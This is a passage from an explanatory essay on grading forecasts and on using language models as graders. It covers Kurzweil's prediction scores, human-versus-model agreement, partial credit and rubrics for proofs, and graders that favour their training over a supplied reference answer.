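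*Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) divided Kurzweil's predictions into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group of volunteers rated the statements separately. A much stricter reader later graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia, including some for 2019.

| Grading | Predictions graded | Counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
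| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% |
| Second group of volunteers | 171 | 30% |
| Strict reading of Wikipedia's list | 59 | 7% |

Kurzweil's figures include "essentially correct" predictions, and the volunteers' figures include "weakly true" ratings.

Late fulfilment explains little of the gap. Kurzweil called 12 predictions "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a year or two. Without them, he would still have scored 78%. The volunteers also allowed for delays, because Armstrong had extended the deadline for the predictions to 2011.

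Kurzweil defends his leniency by citing his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Kurzweil bet that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a human in conversation. If a computer first passes in 2033, Kapor wins the money, but Kurzweil argues that his own vision would still be essentially correct because his critics expect it to take centuries, if it happens at all. This is a good argument for partial credit, but full credit would give no advantage to a forecaster who named the right year.

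Vague wording probably matters more. Kurzweil predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and graded the prediction correct by counting music players, cameras and phones as portable computers. When critics disputed his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used", he replied that most chips for image sensors already had this design, but IEEE Spectrum considered such chips a niche product.

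Armstrong asked the volunteers to decide what words such as "most" and "routinely" would have meant to a reader in 1999, and to give ambiguous statements no benefit of the doubt. This rule is better because it stops the grader from choosing a meaning that fits the outcome. But the volunteers could also be wrong about the facts. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that they might not know how widespread some new technologies already were.

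Graders also treated partly correct predictions differently. Kurzweil predicted that computers with high-resolution displays would range in size from rings, pins and credit cards to thin books, and he graded this prediction essentially correct. The strict reader rejected a similar prediction on Wikipedia's list because only the book-sized computers had arrived and the sentence joined the sizes with "and".

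Scores also depend on how graders divide the text into predictions. One of Armstrong's volunteers rated as false the statement that intelligent roads were in use for long-distance travel, and rated as true the next statement, that local roads were still mostly conventional. The two statements earn 50% if scored separately, but nothing if scored as one prediction under a strict rule. Even Kurzweil's own count of his predictions rose from 108 to 147 within a year.

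The two groups of volunteers had nearly the same instructions but differed by 12 percentage points. Letting the second group choose which statements to rate explains little of this difference, because they rated all but one. Only the first group was told to judge each statement separately from its neighbours, so the second may have rejected some statements because a related one was false.

The volunteers' percentages are also shares of all ratings, which can differ from the share of predictions that came true. In a later volunteer grading of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, 12% of the ratings were "true", but the average rating rounded to "true" for only 3 of 105 predictions.

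A strict grader's percentages are most useful for comparing people. The reader who gave Kurzweil 7% gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, the futurist Patrick Dixon 10% and the programmer Steve Yegge 50%. This comparison is rough, because Yegge made only nine predictions, mostly about the next five to ten years, and the grader chose him because he had a good record. If the grader had given credit for getting the general direction right, Yegge would have scored 7 or 8 out of 9.

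### Grading Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

The consultancy Arb Research graded predictions from the nonfiction of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) concluded that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time, and Heinlein about 35% of the time.

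Arb gave 2 points to a prediction that was unambiguously right, 1 to one that was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 to one that was unambiguously wrong. The percentages leave out the middle grade, which can make a forecaster look more accurate than they were. For example, someone with 40 right, 20 in the middle and 40 wrong scores 50% if the grader drops the middle group, but 40% if those 20 count as misses. The middle grade also combines ambiguous predictions, where nobody can tell whether they came true, with near misses, which clearly did not.

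According to the blog Cold Takes, Arb offered readers $5 for each entry in its data that it changed after a complaint. Some complaints were about what a sentence meant. Heinlein had predicted that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft through a continent-wide radar network. Arb first graded this as right, apparently because planes have autopilots. A reader objected that Heinlein meant central control. Arb changed the grade to ambiguous, but the reader still considered the prediction a complete miss.

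Arb and the reader never agreed on another of Heinlein's predictions, that interplanetary travel was "waiting at your front door", cash on delivery. Arb took this to mean commercial trips for ordinary customers. The reader took it to mean that the technology would be ready for anyone willing to fund it, and thought Heinlein was right.

Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, five of them spent collecting the texts. Automating the rest would reduce the work of grading other writers. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Spicer tried this on a newspaper article by Asimov, using two OpenAI models from 2024. Arb had found 14 predictions in the article, and a model found 15. Ten predictions appeared in both sets, and Arb and the model gave the same score to seven of them. The model's scores were generally harsher, even though Spicer had adjusted the prompt to bring them closer to Arb's.

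A sample of ten is too small to show how well the model grades. With seven agreements, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. Finding the predictions was also unreliable, since repeated runs on the same article produced between 12 and 17 predictions with o1, the better model, and between 6 and 17 with GPT-4o. A forecaster's percentage could therefore change from run to run even if every grade stayed the same.

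### Can a model replace one of the graders?

When people disagree this much, no model can match all of them. Nagl and colleagues therefore asked whether a model's grades differ from people's grades more than people's grades differ from each other. For each of 15 German legal cases, they selected one solution written by a person, one by a person with AI help and one by a model alone. Three reviewers graded each of the 45 solutions blind on a 100-point rubric. Each case's author also graded its solutions, but the researchers left those grades out of the comparison because the author knew the intended solution.

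The main model grader, GPT-5.4-mini, used the same rubric and also saw a reference solution. Its grades had a correlation of 0.76 and a kappa of 0.60 with the human grades.

The researchers also used a test by Calderon and colleagues that leaves out one reviewer at a time and checks whether the model's score or that reviewer's score is closer to those of the other reviewers. For example, three reviewers might give a solution 50, 60 and 75 points, and the model might give it 66.

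| Reviewer left out | Average of the other two | Reviewer's distance | Model's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67.5 | 17.5 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 62.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 75 | 55 | 20 | 11 |

The model is closer than two of the three reviewers. The full test repeats the comparison across many solutions and gives the model a small allowance because it costs less than a person. A model passes if it does well enough against at least half of the reviewers.

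Nagl and colleagues tested six model graders, and two of them, from different companies, passed the test on human-written solutions. This is good evidence that a model could replace one reviewer when grading people's work. It is weaker evidence that a model could do so when grading AI forecasts, because the model would have to do as well on text written by AI.

The test also becomes easier for a model to pass as reviewers disagree more. If their scores were mostly noise, a model that gave every solution the same middling score would often be closer to the other reviewers than the left-out reviewer was. Researchers should therefore also check that the model can tell good answers from bad ones. The correlation of 0.76 suggests that GPT-5.4-mini can do this.

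### Is human agreement a ceiling?

A model grader can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other, though researchers often treat agreement between people as the upper limit. The raters in Lehner's study, for example, agreed with each other 79% of the time, but each was probably right about 88% of the time, so a perfect grader would have agreed with each of them that often.

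Numerical scores work the same way. If two people's scores correlate at 0.64, and their errors are independent and equally large, a perfect grader's scores would correlate at √0.64 = 0.80 with either person's scores and at about 0.92 with the average of three such people's scores. The same grades from a model therefore look better when researchers compare them with a panel's average than with one person's scores.

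High agreement with people doesn't prove that a model grades well, because the model may share their mistakes. Karvetski's human raters favoured long explanations, for example, and a model that learned to do the same would agree with them more but grade worse.

### When more than one grade is reasonable

These calculations treat disagreement as error, but sometimes two different grades are both reasonable. In the Belgian example, careful graders may disagree about whether the new three-party coalition is centrist. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls such grading tasks indeterminate.

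Researchers usually ask each person for one label and treat the most common label as correct. Guerdan and colleagues point out that this mixes up different reasons for disagreement. People may interpret the task differently, make careless mistakes, or find several labels reasonable and have to pick one.

Suppose ten people grade the claim that the Belgian coalition is centrist. Four think only "yes" is reasonable, three think only "no" is, and three would accept either. The vote is 7 to 3 for "yes" if the last three all pick "yes", but 6 to 4 for "no" if they all pick "no", even though nobody's view of the coalition has changed.

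Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting graders mark every label they find reasonable. In this example, seven people would accept "yes" and six would accept "no", so both answers are clearly defensible. For a yes/no question, a third option meaning "both are reasonable" collects the same information. This option should be separate from "don't know", which a grader may choose because they lack the facts.

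Forcing people to choose one grade can also lead researchers to pick the wrong model grader. Suppose 70 of 100 forecasts have a clear grade. For the other 30, both grades are reasonable, but most people grade them "wrong" when they have to choose. The table compares two model graders.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct grades on the 70 clear forecasts | 60 | 68 |
| Matches with the majority on the other 30 | 27 | 9 |
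| Agreement with the majority's labels | 87% | 77% |
| Reasonable grades overall | 90% | 98% |

Model A agrees with the majority more often because it resolves doubtful cases the way people do, but it makes five times as many real mistakes.

Guerdan and colleagues found a similar problem when they had five commercial language models rate the toxicity of text. The model they selected with the usual method performed up to 34% worse than the one they selected by allowing for several reasonable labels. They judged performance by how well the ratings would work in practice, such as for deciding which texts to block or estimating how many are toxic.

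The effect may be smaller for forecasts, since whether a text is toxic is usually more a matter of opinion than whether an event happened. Existing datasets also tend to contain only one label per person, so researchers must make assumptions about how people choose between labels they find reasonable. Asking even a small group of graders to mark every label they would accept would help test those assumptions.

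Tournament organizers would still have to score forecasts on which two graders reasonably disagree. They could calculate the results once with the more generous grades and once with the stricter ones. If the same forecaster wins both times, they can name a winner without settling the disagreements.

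## Can model graders give partial credit reliably?

Model graders are least reliable when an answer is partly right. Feng and colleagues found that "partial" verdicts changed between runs. Tournament organizers could avoid this problem by allowing only "right" and "wrong", but a mostly right forecast would then score no better than an entirely wrong one. The evidence on whether to keep a middle grade looks contradictory, largely because the way researchers converted three grades into two influenced their results.

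### Two verdicts or three?

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied long reports by three AI research agents. Experts wrote 101 questions and 2,593 criteria for judging the answers, such as whether a report on a medical treatment mentions its side effects. People and three model graders marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied.

The models' agreement with people was between 0.53 and 0.57 on these three verdicts. It rose to between 0.72 and 0.76 when the researchers counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". They concluded that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to separate good reports from bad ones.

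Their measure, macro F1, is the unweighted average of a separate score for each verdict, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. A verdict's score is twice the number of criteria to which both graders gave it, divided by the number to which the person gave it plus the number to which the model did. The table shows invented verdicts on 100 criteria.

| | Model: satisfied | Model: partial | Model: not satisfied | Total |
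|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person: satisfied | 47 | 7 | 6 | 60 |
| Person: partial | 7 | 4 | 4 | 15 |
| Person: not satisfied | 6 | 4 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 60 | 15 | 25 | 100 |

The F1 scores are 0.78 for "satisfied", 0.27 for "partial" and 0.60 for "not satisfied", so macro F1 is 0.55. If we merge the last two verdicts, the person and the model each mark 40 criteria "not satisfied" and agree on 27 of them, and macro F1 rises to 0.73. These figures are close to the real ones. The score rises even though neither grader has reconsidered any criterion. Merging two categories can turn disagreements into agreements but can't create new disagreements.

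Chance agreement is also higher with two verdicts than with three, but this explains only a small part of the gap in macro F1. If the model kept its total for each verdict but assigned the verdicts at random, macro F1 would be about 0.33 with three verdicts and 0.50 with two. Rescaling the published figures so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1 gives roughly 0.29 to 0.35 for three verdicts and 0.43 to 0.52 for two.

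Agreement can be higher with three verdicts than with two if the measure treats small disagreements as less serious. For the invented grades, merging the three verdicts into two raises plain kappa from 0.39 to 0.46, but weighted kappa for the original three, with squared distances as weights, is 0.52. The person and the model often differ by one step, and the merger turns some of those small differences into complete disagreements.

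Merging the grading options lowered the three agents' scores by 6 to 8 points out of 100 and left their order unchanged. This fits the view that partial credit made little difference, but three agents are too few to test it. A fairer comparison would have people and models grade the same reports twice, once on each scale.

### A conversion that favours the middle grade

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping the middle grade. In its tests, models planned which software tools to call for a task, such as checking whether a purchase was unusual for a customer. Six model graders gave each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on four aspects, including the choice of tools and the order of the steps. The researchers compared these grades with the scores of a rule-based program that was given the correct plan.

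To try a two-way scale, they changed each 0.5 to 0 if the program's score was below 0.5, and to 1 otherwise. Every 0.5 therefore counted as agreement, and a grader that always answered 0.5 would have had perfect agreement. GPT-OSS-20B, which gave 0.5 in 26.5% of its verdicts, rose from 84% to 97% agreement and from fifth place to first. QwQ-32B gave 0.5 less often and fell from first to joint fourth.

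Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion inflates these scores, but they still treat the changed ranking as a sign that the middle verdict carries information that a two-way scale loses. However, the conversion uses the right answer to reinterpret each 0.5, so the changed ranking can't show how much information the grader's 0.5 carried.

The data on disagreements are more useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B, the two graders that agreed least, gave different verdicts about 30% of the time but opposite verdicts only 0.9% of the time. When they disagreed, Claude most often gave 1 and GPT-OSS-20B gave 0.5, so they differed mainly in how harshly they treated small faults.

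Converting these verdicts to two categories could make the graders look much better or much worse. They would disagree on 27.4% of verdicts if every 0.5 became 0, but on only 3.2% if every 0.5 became 1. Chance would explain most of the agreement in the second case, because hardly any zeros would remain. Anyone who converts partial grades should therefore choose which way to round in advance and publish the results for both.

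Half credit in the reference scores is also a matter of opinion. A person who checked the program's scores for 120 hard tasks agreed with 92.7% of them overall, but with only 82.5% of the scores for the details given to each tool. In most disagreements, the program had deducted marks for extra details that the person considered harmless. With the person's corrections as the standard, QwQ-32B fell from first to fourth among the graders on those tasks.

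### Does it matter if the scale ends at 5, 10 or 100?

Researchers have tested longer scales less often, and the results depend heavily on the task. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six language models score 150 items on three scales. The table shows the intraclass correlation between the students' average score and the models'.

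| Task | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Open-ended questions | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall and on four of the six tasks. But its lead over the 0–100 scale was only 0.013, while the gap between the easiest and hardest tasks was about 0.4. With just 25 items per task, some of the differences between scales may be due to chance.

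The study also doesn't show whether coarse grades are better than fine ones. Graders could use fractions on every scale, so they could give the same grade as 3.5 out of 5, 7 out of 10 or 70 out of 100. Any real difference between the scales must come from how people and models use the numbers. Li and colleagues didn't test a scale with only two or three grades.

The results do support using one scale throughout a tournament. When the same model graded the same open-ended answers on all three scales, agreement between its scores averaged only 0.74, even with the scores converted to a common range.

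### Proofs graded from 0 to 7

Mathematical proofs are a hard test of partial credit because a grader has to judge how much progress an unfinished argument makes. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, each problem is worth 7 points.

According to *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025), model graders in early studies such as *Proof or Bluff* (2025) were unreliable, and often near chance, at telling invalid solutions from correct ones or applying rubrics consistently.

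When Mahdavi and colleagues ran their study, Gemini 2.5 Pro could recognise complete proofs but still struggled to measure progress in incomplete ones. They had it grade AI-written solutions to 2025 olympiad problems and compared its grades with those people had already given. Given only the problem and the solution, it almost never awarded fewer than 3 points. Only 32% of its grades were within one point of the human grade, whereas giving every solution the most common grade would have achieved 56%.

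The researchers then gave the model reference solutions and had it write a rubric for each problem. It grouped similar references, chose the group closest to the solution it was grading, broke that approach into steps and divided the 7 points among them. The best version for these problems based points on milestones, which are intermediate results that a solution could prove by any method. The table also includes a second set of 90 solutions to harder problems.

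| What the grader used | 2025 olympiads: average error | 2025 olympiads: weighted kappa | Harder problems: average error | Harder problems: weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and solution only | 2.32 | 0.36 | 1.76 | 0.43 |
| Similar reference solution | 2.27 | 0.42 | 1.58 | 0.55 |
| Reference and rubric | 1.49 | 0.67 | 1.26 | 0.70 |
| Reference and milestone rubric | 1.26 | 0.73 | 1.20 | 0.71 |

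Most of the improvement came with the rubric. Extra computation doesn't explain this gain, because averaging grades from several runs of the simple grader didn't consistently help.

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, found a similar pattern with 435 solutions to 145 competition problems. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, OpenAI's o3 was within one point of the experts' grade 50% of the time. A reference solution alone raised this to 65%, a marking scheme alone to 73%, and both together to 77%. Experts who graded the same solution were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

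Without these materials, o3 scored weak proofs (those the experts had given 0 to 2 points) about 1.7 points too high. It scored strong proofs about 0.8 points lower than it did with the materials. This pushes grades towards the middle, which helps weak contestants and hurts strong ones. Shifting every grade by the same amount can't correct both errors.

Part of the marking scheme's benefit comes from the test's design, because the experts had used the same scheme. When the researchers replaced it with a newly generated one, o3's agreement with the experts fell. Mahdavi and colleagues provide stronger evidence of the benefit, since their model wrote its rubrics from reference solutions instead of copying the human graders' rules.

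Ma and colleagues also tested whether fine grades help in choosing between answers. For each of 29 problems, graders picked one of 16 proofs. The final grader, ProofGrader, takes the median of five runs of o3 with both materials. Its choices averaged 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for the best possible choices and 2.48 for a right-or-wrong grader. A right-or-wrong grader can't choose between two proofs it marks the same, even if one is much better. But some of ProofGrader's lead may come from its marking schemes and repeated runs.

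### Good averages, unreliable single grades

A model grader can rank AI systems well even if many of its individual grades are wrong. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had people and a grader based on Gemini 2.5 Pro score proofs by 14 publicly available AI systems. The grader saw a reference solution and grading guidelines. Its average scores for the systems correlated with the human averages at 0.96 on 30 basic problems and 0.93 on 30 advanced ones. For a group of 170 internal systems, the correlation was 0.87.

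The researchers also gave models 1,000 proofs, one at a time, with no reference or guidelines, and asked them to label each one correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect. The best model matched the human category only 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

Luong and colleagues attribute the contrast to the missing materials and to averaging. Suppose a grader's error on a single proof has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the errors are independent, the error in an average of 30 proofs has a standard deviation of 2 ÷ √30, or about 0.37 points. If the systems' true averages have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, their correlation with the grader's averages is about 0.97.

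Averaging helps a forecasting tournament in the same way. An error of 0.37 points hardly affects a comparison between a strong system and a weak one, but it can reverse the order of two systems with similar scores.

A middle grade also needs a stated value. Of the four labels in this study, "partial" was worth 1 point out of 7, whereas Sharma and colleagues gave "partially satisfied" half credit. A grader who knows only the word "partial" could assume either value.

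### What to give the grader

Lin's study of exam grading seems to contradict the study of proof grading by Ma and colleagues. In Lin's study, the reference answer mattered more than the criteria, and once the graders had a rubric, the choice of grader explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores. In the study by Ma and colleagues, criteria helped more than a reference, and the choice of model mattered a great deal. With the same reference solutions and marking schemes, o3's average error was 0.96 points and GPT-4o's was 2.20.

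The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A grader can check many exam answers point by point against the reference. A reference proof shows a complete solution but not how much credit a partial one deserves, and the grader still has to find the mistakes in an unfamiliar argument. Lin's figure also shows only that the graders gave similar scores, not that the scores were right.

References can also mislead a grader. In the tests by Verma and colleagues, showing Gemini 2.5 Pro the correct plan lowered its agreement with the program by 3.9 points. In one case, Gemini gave half marks for the order of the steps without the reference but full marks with it, although the last of the three steps was missing. When the researchers substituted a reference from a different task, Gemini's agreement stayed the same on medium and hard tasks, which suggests that it made little use of the reference's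 content.

Small changes to the criteria can also affect how well model graders match people. Sharma and colleagues found that adding a few short examples to each criterion raised agreement on two-way verdicts by 0.01 to 0.03. Having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered agreement by about 0.2, to between 0.51 and 0.56. Random verdicts would score about 0.50, so the rewriting left the graders only slightly better than chance. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the longer versions changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis.

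The default grade also matters. Verma and colleagues told graders to award full marks unless they saw a clear fault. When the graders had no reference, changing the default to half marks improved agreement on hard tasks by 4 to 6 points for plans by the two weakest models, but by at most 1 point for the three stronger models. A generous default therefore hides faults mainly in the plans of weak models.

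### One overall grade or a list of criteria?

A grader can give a forecast one overall grade or judge it against several criteria and add up the results. Take a longer version of the Belgian forecast: "The government will fall by the end of June, when a small party walks out over the budget. A centrist coalition will take office by the end of September." Suppose the party walks out over pensions instead. The rest happens as before, with a resignation on 24 June and a cabinet of two centrist parties and a nationalist one in October.

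Sharma and colleagues give each criterion a weight from −5 to 5. Positive weights reward good features and negative ones penalise faults, such as false statements. The score is the sum of the weights earned divided by the sum of all positive weights. This table applies the method to the Belgian forecast.

| What the forecast predicted | Weight | Yes/no verdict | Verdict with a middle grade |
|---|---|---|---|
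| The government falls by 30 June | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| A small party's exit over the budget brings it down | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A new cabinet takes office by 30 September | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The new cabinet is centrist | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score | | 5 ÷ 15 = 0.33 | 8.5 ÷ 15 = 0.57 |

The middle grade makes a large difference, but the organizers can get the same result from yes/no verdicts by splitting two of the criteria. The small party's exit and the dispute over the budget become separate criteria worth 1.5 points each. "Most of the parties are centrist" and "no other party joins" become separate criteria worth 2 points each. The forecast then earns 5 + 1.5 + 2 = 8.5 points, which again gives a score of 0.57.

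A list of yes-or-no questions is probably the best way to give partial credit, because whoever writes it decides how much each part is worth before anyone knows the outcome. The writer can't anticipate everything, though. If the list doesn't separate an exit from the reason for it, the grader has to give a forecast that got the exit right and the reason wrong either too much credit or none.

An overall grade takes less work and can allow for unexpected details. But one grader might give this forecast 4 out of 5 for predicting the fall of the government, while another gives it 2 because it got the coalition wrong. The grades don't show why they disagree. With a list of criteria, the organizers can see which one caused the disagreement and ask a third person to settle it.

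In the proof studies, graders were more accurate when they had a rubric as well as a reference solution. Adding the rubric cut the average error from 2.27 to 1.49 points in the study by Mahdavi and colleagues, and from 1.33 to 0.96 for o3 in the study by Ma and colleagues. But detailed instructions don't always help. Verma and colleagues compared prompts that defined each aspect of a plan with prompts that only named the aspects. For one pair of grader and planning model, the definitions improved agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points. For another pair, they improved it by 3.9 points on easy tasks and lowered it by 0.8 on hard ones.

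### When one criterion depends on another

Adding up points for each criterion treats the criteria as independent, even when one decision settles several of them. Suppose a grader sees that Belgium's ministers are still in office as caretakers and concludes that the government hasn't fallen. The grader then rejects both the first criterion and the claim that a small party brought the government down. Only "most of the parties are centrist" still earns points, so this one judgment lowers the score from 0.57 to 0.13.

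Similarly, if the government had survived the year, the forecaster would have failed every criterion because of one basic mistake. A list of 20 criteria may look like 20 pieces of evidence about a forecaster's skill when it contains only two or three.

A total score also doesn't show which criteria a report failed. Sharma and colleagues point out that a score of 60% could mean a report has serious gaps in its core requirements or merely lacks polish, so they distinguish mandatory criteria from optional ones. Publishing a separate score for the mandatory criteria would help readers tell these cases apart.

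Olympiad marking schemes account for dependence between steps by capping the total score. In one scheme that Ma and colleagues reproduce, the four steps of a proof are worth 1, 2, 2 and 2 points, but a proof with a flawed key lemma can earn at most 5, and one that stops after the second step can earn at most 3. Even with such rules, ProofGrader sometimes deducted points twice for the same flaw. It also gave credit to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme even though their central claims were false.

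Limits like these suit the reasoning behind a forecast better than the predictions themselves. A step in a proof is worthless if it relies on something false, but a prediction can come true even if the forecaster made it for the wrong reason. For example, a prediction that the Belgian government will fall is still correct if the government falls over pensions and the forecaster expected a different cause.

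For predictions that depend on each other, forecasters can give conditional probabilities. Let *p* be the probability that the government falls, and let *r* be the probability that its successor is centrist if it does. Let *x* be 1 if the government falls and 0 if not, and let *y* be 1 if its successor is centrist and 0 if not. The penalty is

(*p* − *x*)² + *x*(*r* − *y*)².

The second term counts only if the government falls, so the rule penalizes a mistake about the fall only once. With *p* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.6, the penalty is 0.49 if the government survives. If it falls and the grader rules that its successor isn't centrist, the penalty is 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45. Forecasters can't affect whether the second term counts, so they still do best by reporting both probabilities honestly.

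### From proofs and reports to forecasts

None of these studies tested graders on forecasts, which should be easier to grade in one respect. Once the outcome is known, the grader only has to compare the forecast with it. Luong and colleagues found that a grader based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the correct answers, made only 9 mistakes in grading 800 short mathematical answers. The much larger errors on proofs may therefore exaggerate how hard it is to grade a short forecast. They are more relevant to long explanations, where the grader has to follow an argument.

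Partial credit is more complicated for forecasts than for proofs. In a proof, it nearly always rewards progress towards a known goal. A forecast can be partly right because it missed the date by a week, named only one of two winners, or predicted something that only partly happened. A single "partial" verdict doesn't distinguish these cases, so the grader should record which one applies and take the amount of credit from a table that the organizers fixed in advance.

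The studies also don't score confidence. A report earns points for each criterion it meets, so a forecaster graded this way would state every likely event as certain. Tournament organizers can instead use yes/no criteria to decide which predictions came true, then score the forecaster's probabilities with a proper scoring rule, such as a kernel score if near misses should count.

The size of the errors is probably out of date, since most of these graders were models from 2025 or earlier. A clear marking scheme is more likely to stay useful, because even a perfect reasoner can't know how much credit the organizers want to give for half an answer.

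Researchers could test this directly and inexpensively by having several people and several models grade a few hundred resolved forecasts twice, once with two possible verdicts and once with three, without seeing their earlier grades. They could then compare how closely the models' grades match the people's on each scale, and check whether adding the middle verdict changes which forecasters score best.

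## Which biases make model graders unfair?

A model grader's random mistakes mostly average out over many forecasts, but a bias pushes certain forecasters' grades in the same direction every time. The bias that matters most for forecasts is a tendency to grade by what the model learned in training instead of by the recorded outcome. A grader with this bias can deny forecasters credit for correctly predicting a change that happened after it was trained.

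### When the outcome contradicts the grader's training

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, measured this tendency by giving graders false reference answers. For one question, whose true answer is the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, a random swap changed the reference to an unrelated person, Joyce John II, and a plausible swap changed it to another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann. The researchers then asked 13 models whether one-sentence answers matched the reference. When the reference is Lehmann, a grader should mark "Lehmann" correct and "Buffon" wrong, even though Buffon is the true answer.

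The table shows how much the accuracy of five graders changed, in percentage points, when false references replaced true ones. FreshQA is a set of questions about facts that range from permanent to fast-changing.

| Grader | Science questions, random swap | Science questions, plausible swap | FreshQA, random swap | FreshQA, plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | −59.8 | −13.2 | −26.2 | −1.4 |
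| GPT-4o | −48.7 | −22.0 | −32.8 | −8.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B | −49.3 | −19.1 | −28.4 | −1.7 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | −13.8 | −3.5 | −3.8 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5 | −2.3 | −1.3 | −2.4 | −0.3 |

When the reference answer was randomly swapped for a false one, Llama-3.3-70B graded only 36.2% of the answers to science questions correctly. Rejecting every answer would have achieved 50%, because half of them matched the false reference. Accuracy fell most on these matching answers, which graders often rejected.

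The graders could make the comparison. When the researchers used a model's own wrong answers as the false references, its grading accuracy hardly fell. Larger models were not reliably better, and Qwen-2.5-32B was more vulnerable than Qwen-2.5-7B. Reasoning before answering seems to matter more, judging from the two versions of Qwen-3-30B. GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets.

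Lee and colleagues also tried to fix the problem in GPT-4o by changing the prompt. This table shows how many points the model's accuracy still fell.

| Prompt | Science questions, random swap | Science questions, plausible swap | FreshQA, random swap | FreshQA, plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| Firmer instructions | 34.1 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 7.4 |
| Worked examples | 49.2 | 26.6 | 28.4 | 9.2 |
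| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 | 35.0 | 2.1 |
| Reasoning, combined over several runs | 65.4 | 11.8 | 39.6 | 1.9 |

None of these prompts solved the problem. Step-by-step reasoning helped when the reference was plausible but made things worse on both of these datasets when it was absurd. Real outcomes are usually plausible, so the results for plausible swaps are more relevant to grading forecasts.

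There is some evidence that better models won't make the problem disappear, although GPT-5's results suggest they will. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, tested GPT-5.2 on a related task, though not as a grader. They gave models passages that contradicted what the models had learned and told them to answer from the passage alone. Some passages were deliberately implausible, such as one that attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party. On these, GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower than on passages that agreed with its training, the largest drop among the six models tested.

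However, GPT-5.2 doesn't always rely on what it learned. A plausible passage that contradicted this knowledge lowered its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%, even though Sun and colleagues had told it to ignore the passage. These results are probably better evidence of how models handle strange claims than of how they would treat an ordinary election result.

Sun and colleagues also checked GPT-4o as a grader on 50 answers. Its kappa with people was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between people. In one case, the reference answer was that you can treat a toothache at home. The graded answer matched this but repeated the passage's advice to put motor oil on the tooth, and GPT-4o marked it wrong. Its task was only to compare the answer with the reference, though many people would be glad to see that answer rejected.

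### Events after the grader's training

Forecasting produces this conflict without deliberate swapping. If a model's training data end in 2024, they include many texts that describe Denys Shmyhal as Ukraine's prime minister. When that model later grades the question about the July 2025 vote, the correct answer, Yulia Svyrydenko, contradicts what it learned.

Lee and colleagues created their conflicts artificially, so their results don't show how often real events after training cause such errors. Their closest evidence comes from FreshQA, where false references harmed grading less on fast-changing facts than on permanent ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that models know fast-changing facts less well and so follow the reference more readily. In the study by Chandak and colleagues, the matchers were right at least 95% of the time on questions like the Ukrainian one, so routine news probably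 causes few errors.

A grader that relies on its training does more harm when the outcome is an upset. Suppose a president who has ruled for twenty years loses an election. Ann predicted that the challenger would win, with 30% confidence, and Ben predicted that the president would win, with 70% confidence. Under the single-guess score, Ann should get 0.51 and Ben −0.49. If the grader assumes from its training that the president won, it reverses both verdicts and gives Ann −0.09 and Ben 0.91. It would then penalize forecasters for correctly predicting the events that are hardest to predict.

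A simple program can prevent the most obvious errors by accepting answers identical to the reference before the model grades them. Organizers can also run a swap test on their own questions and reject any grader that fails it. Repeating the recorded outcome in the prompt may help too, because Sun and colleagues found that models followed a passage more closely when it appeared several times.

Hindsight bias is a different problem, in which the grader accepts the outcome but lets it affect how it reads the forecast, much as the models in the experiments by Belem and colleagues did with trivia. Researchers could test for this directly by showing a grader the same vague forecast with a positive outcome, a negative outcome and no outcome, then comparing the probabilities it infers. The swapped-reference method would suit this test well, because it changes only the outcome and keeps the forecast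 the same.

### Too lenient without a reference

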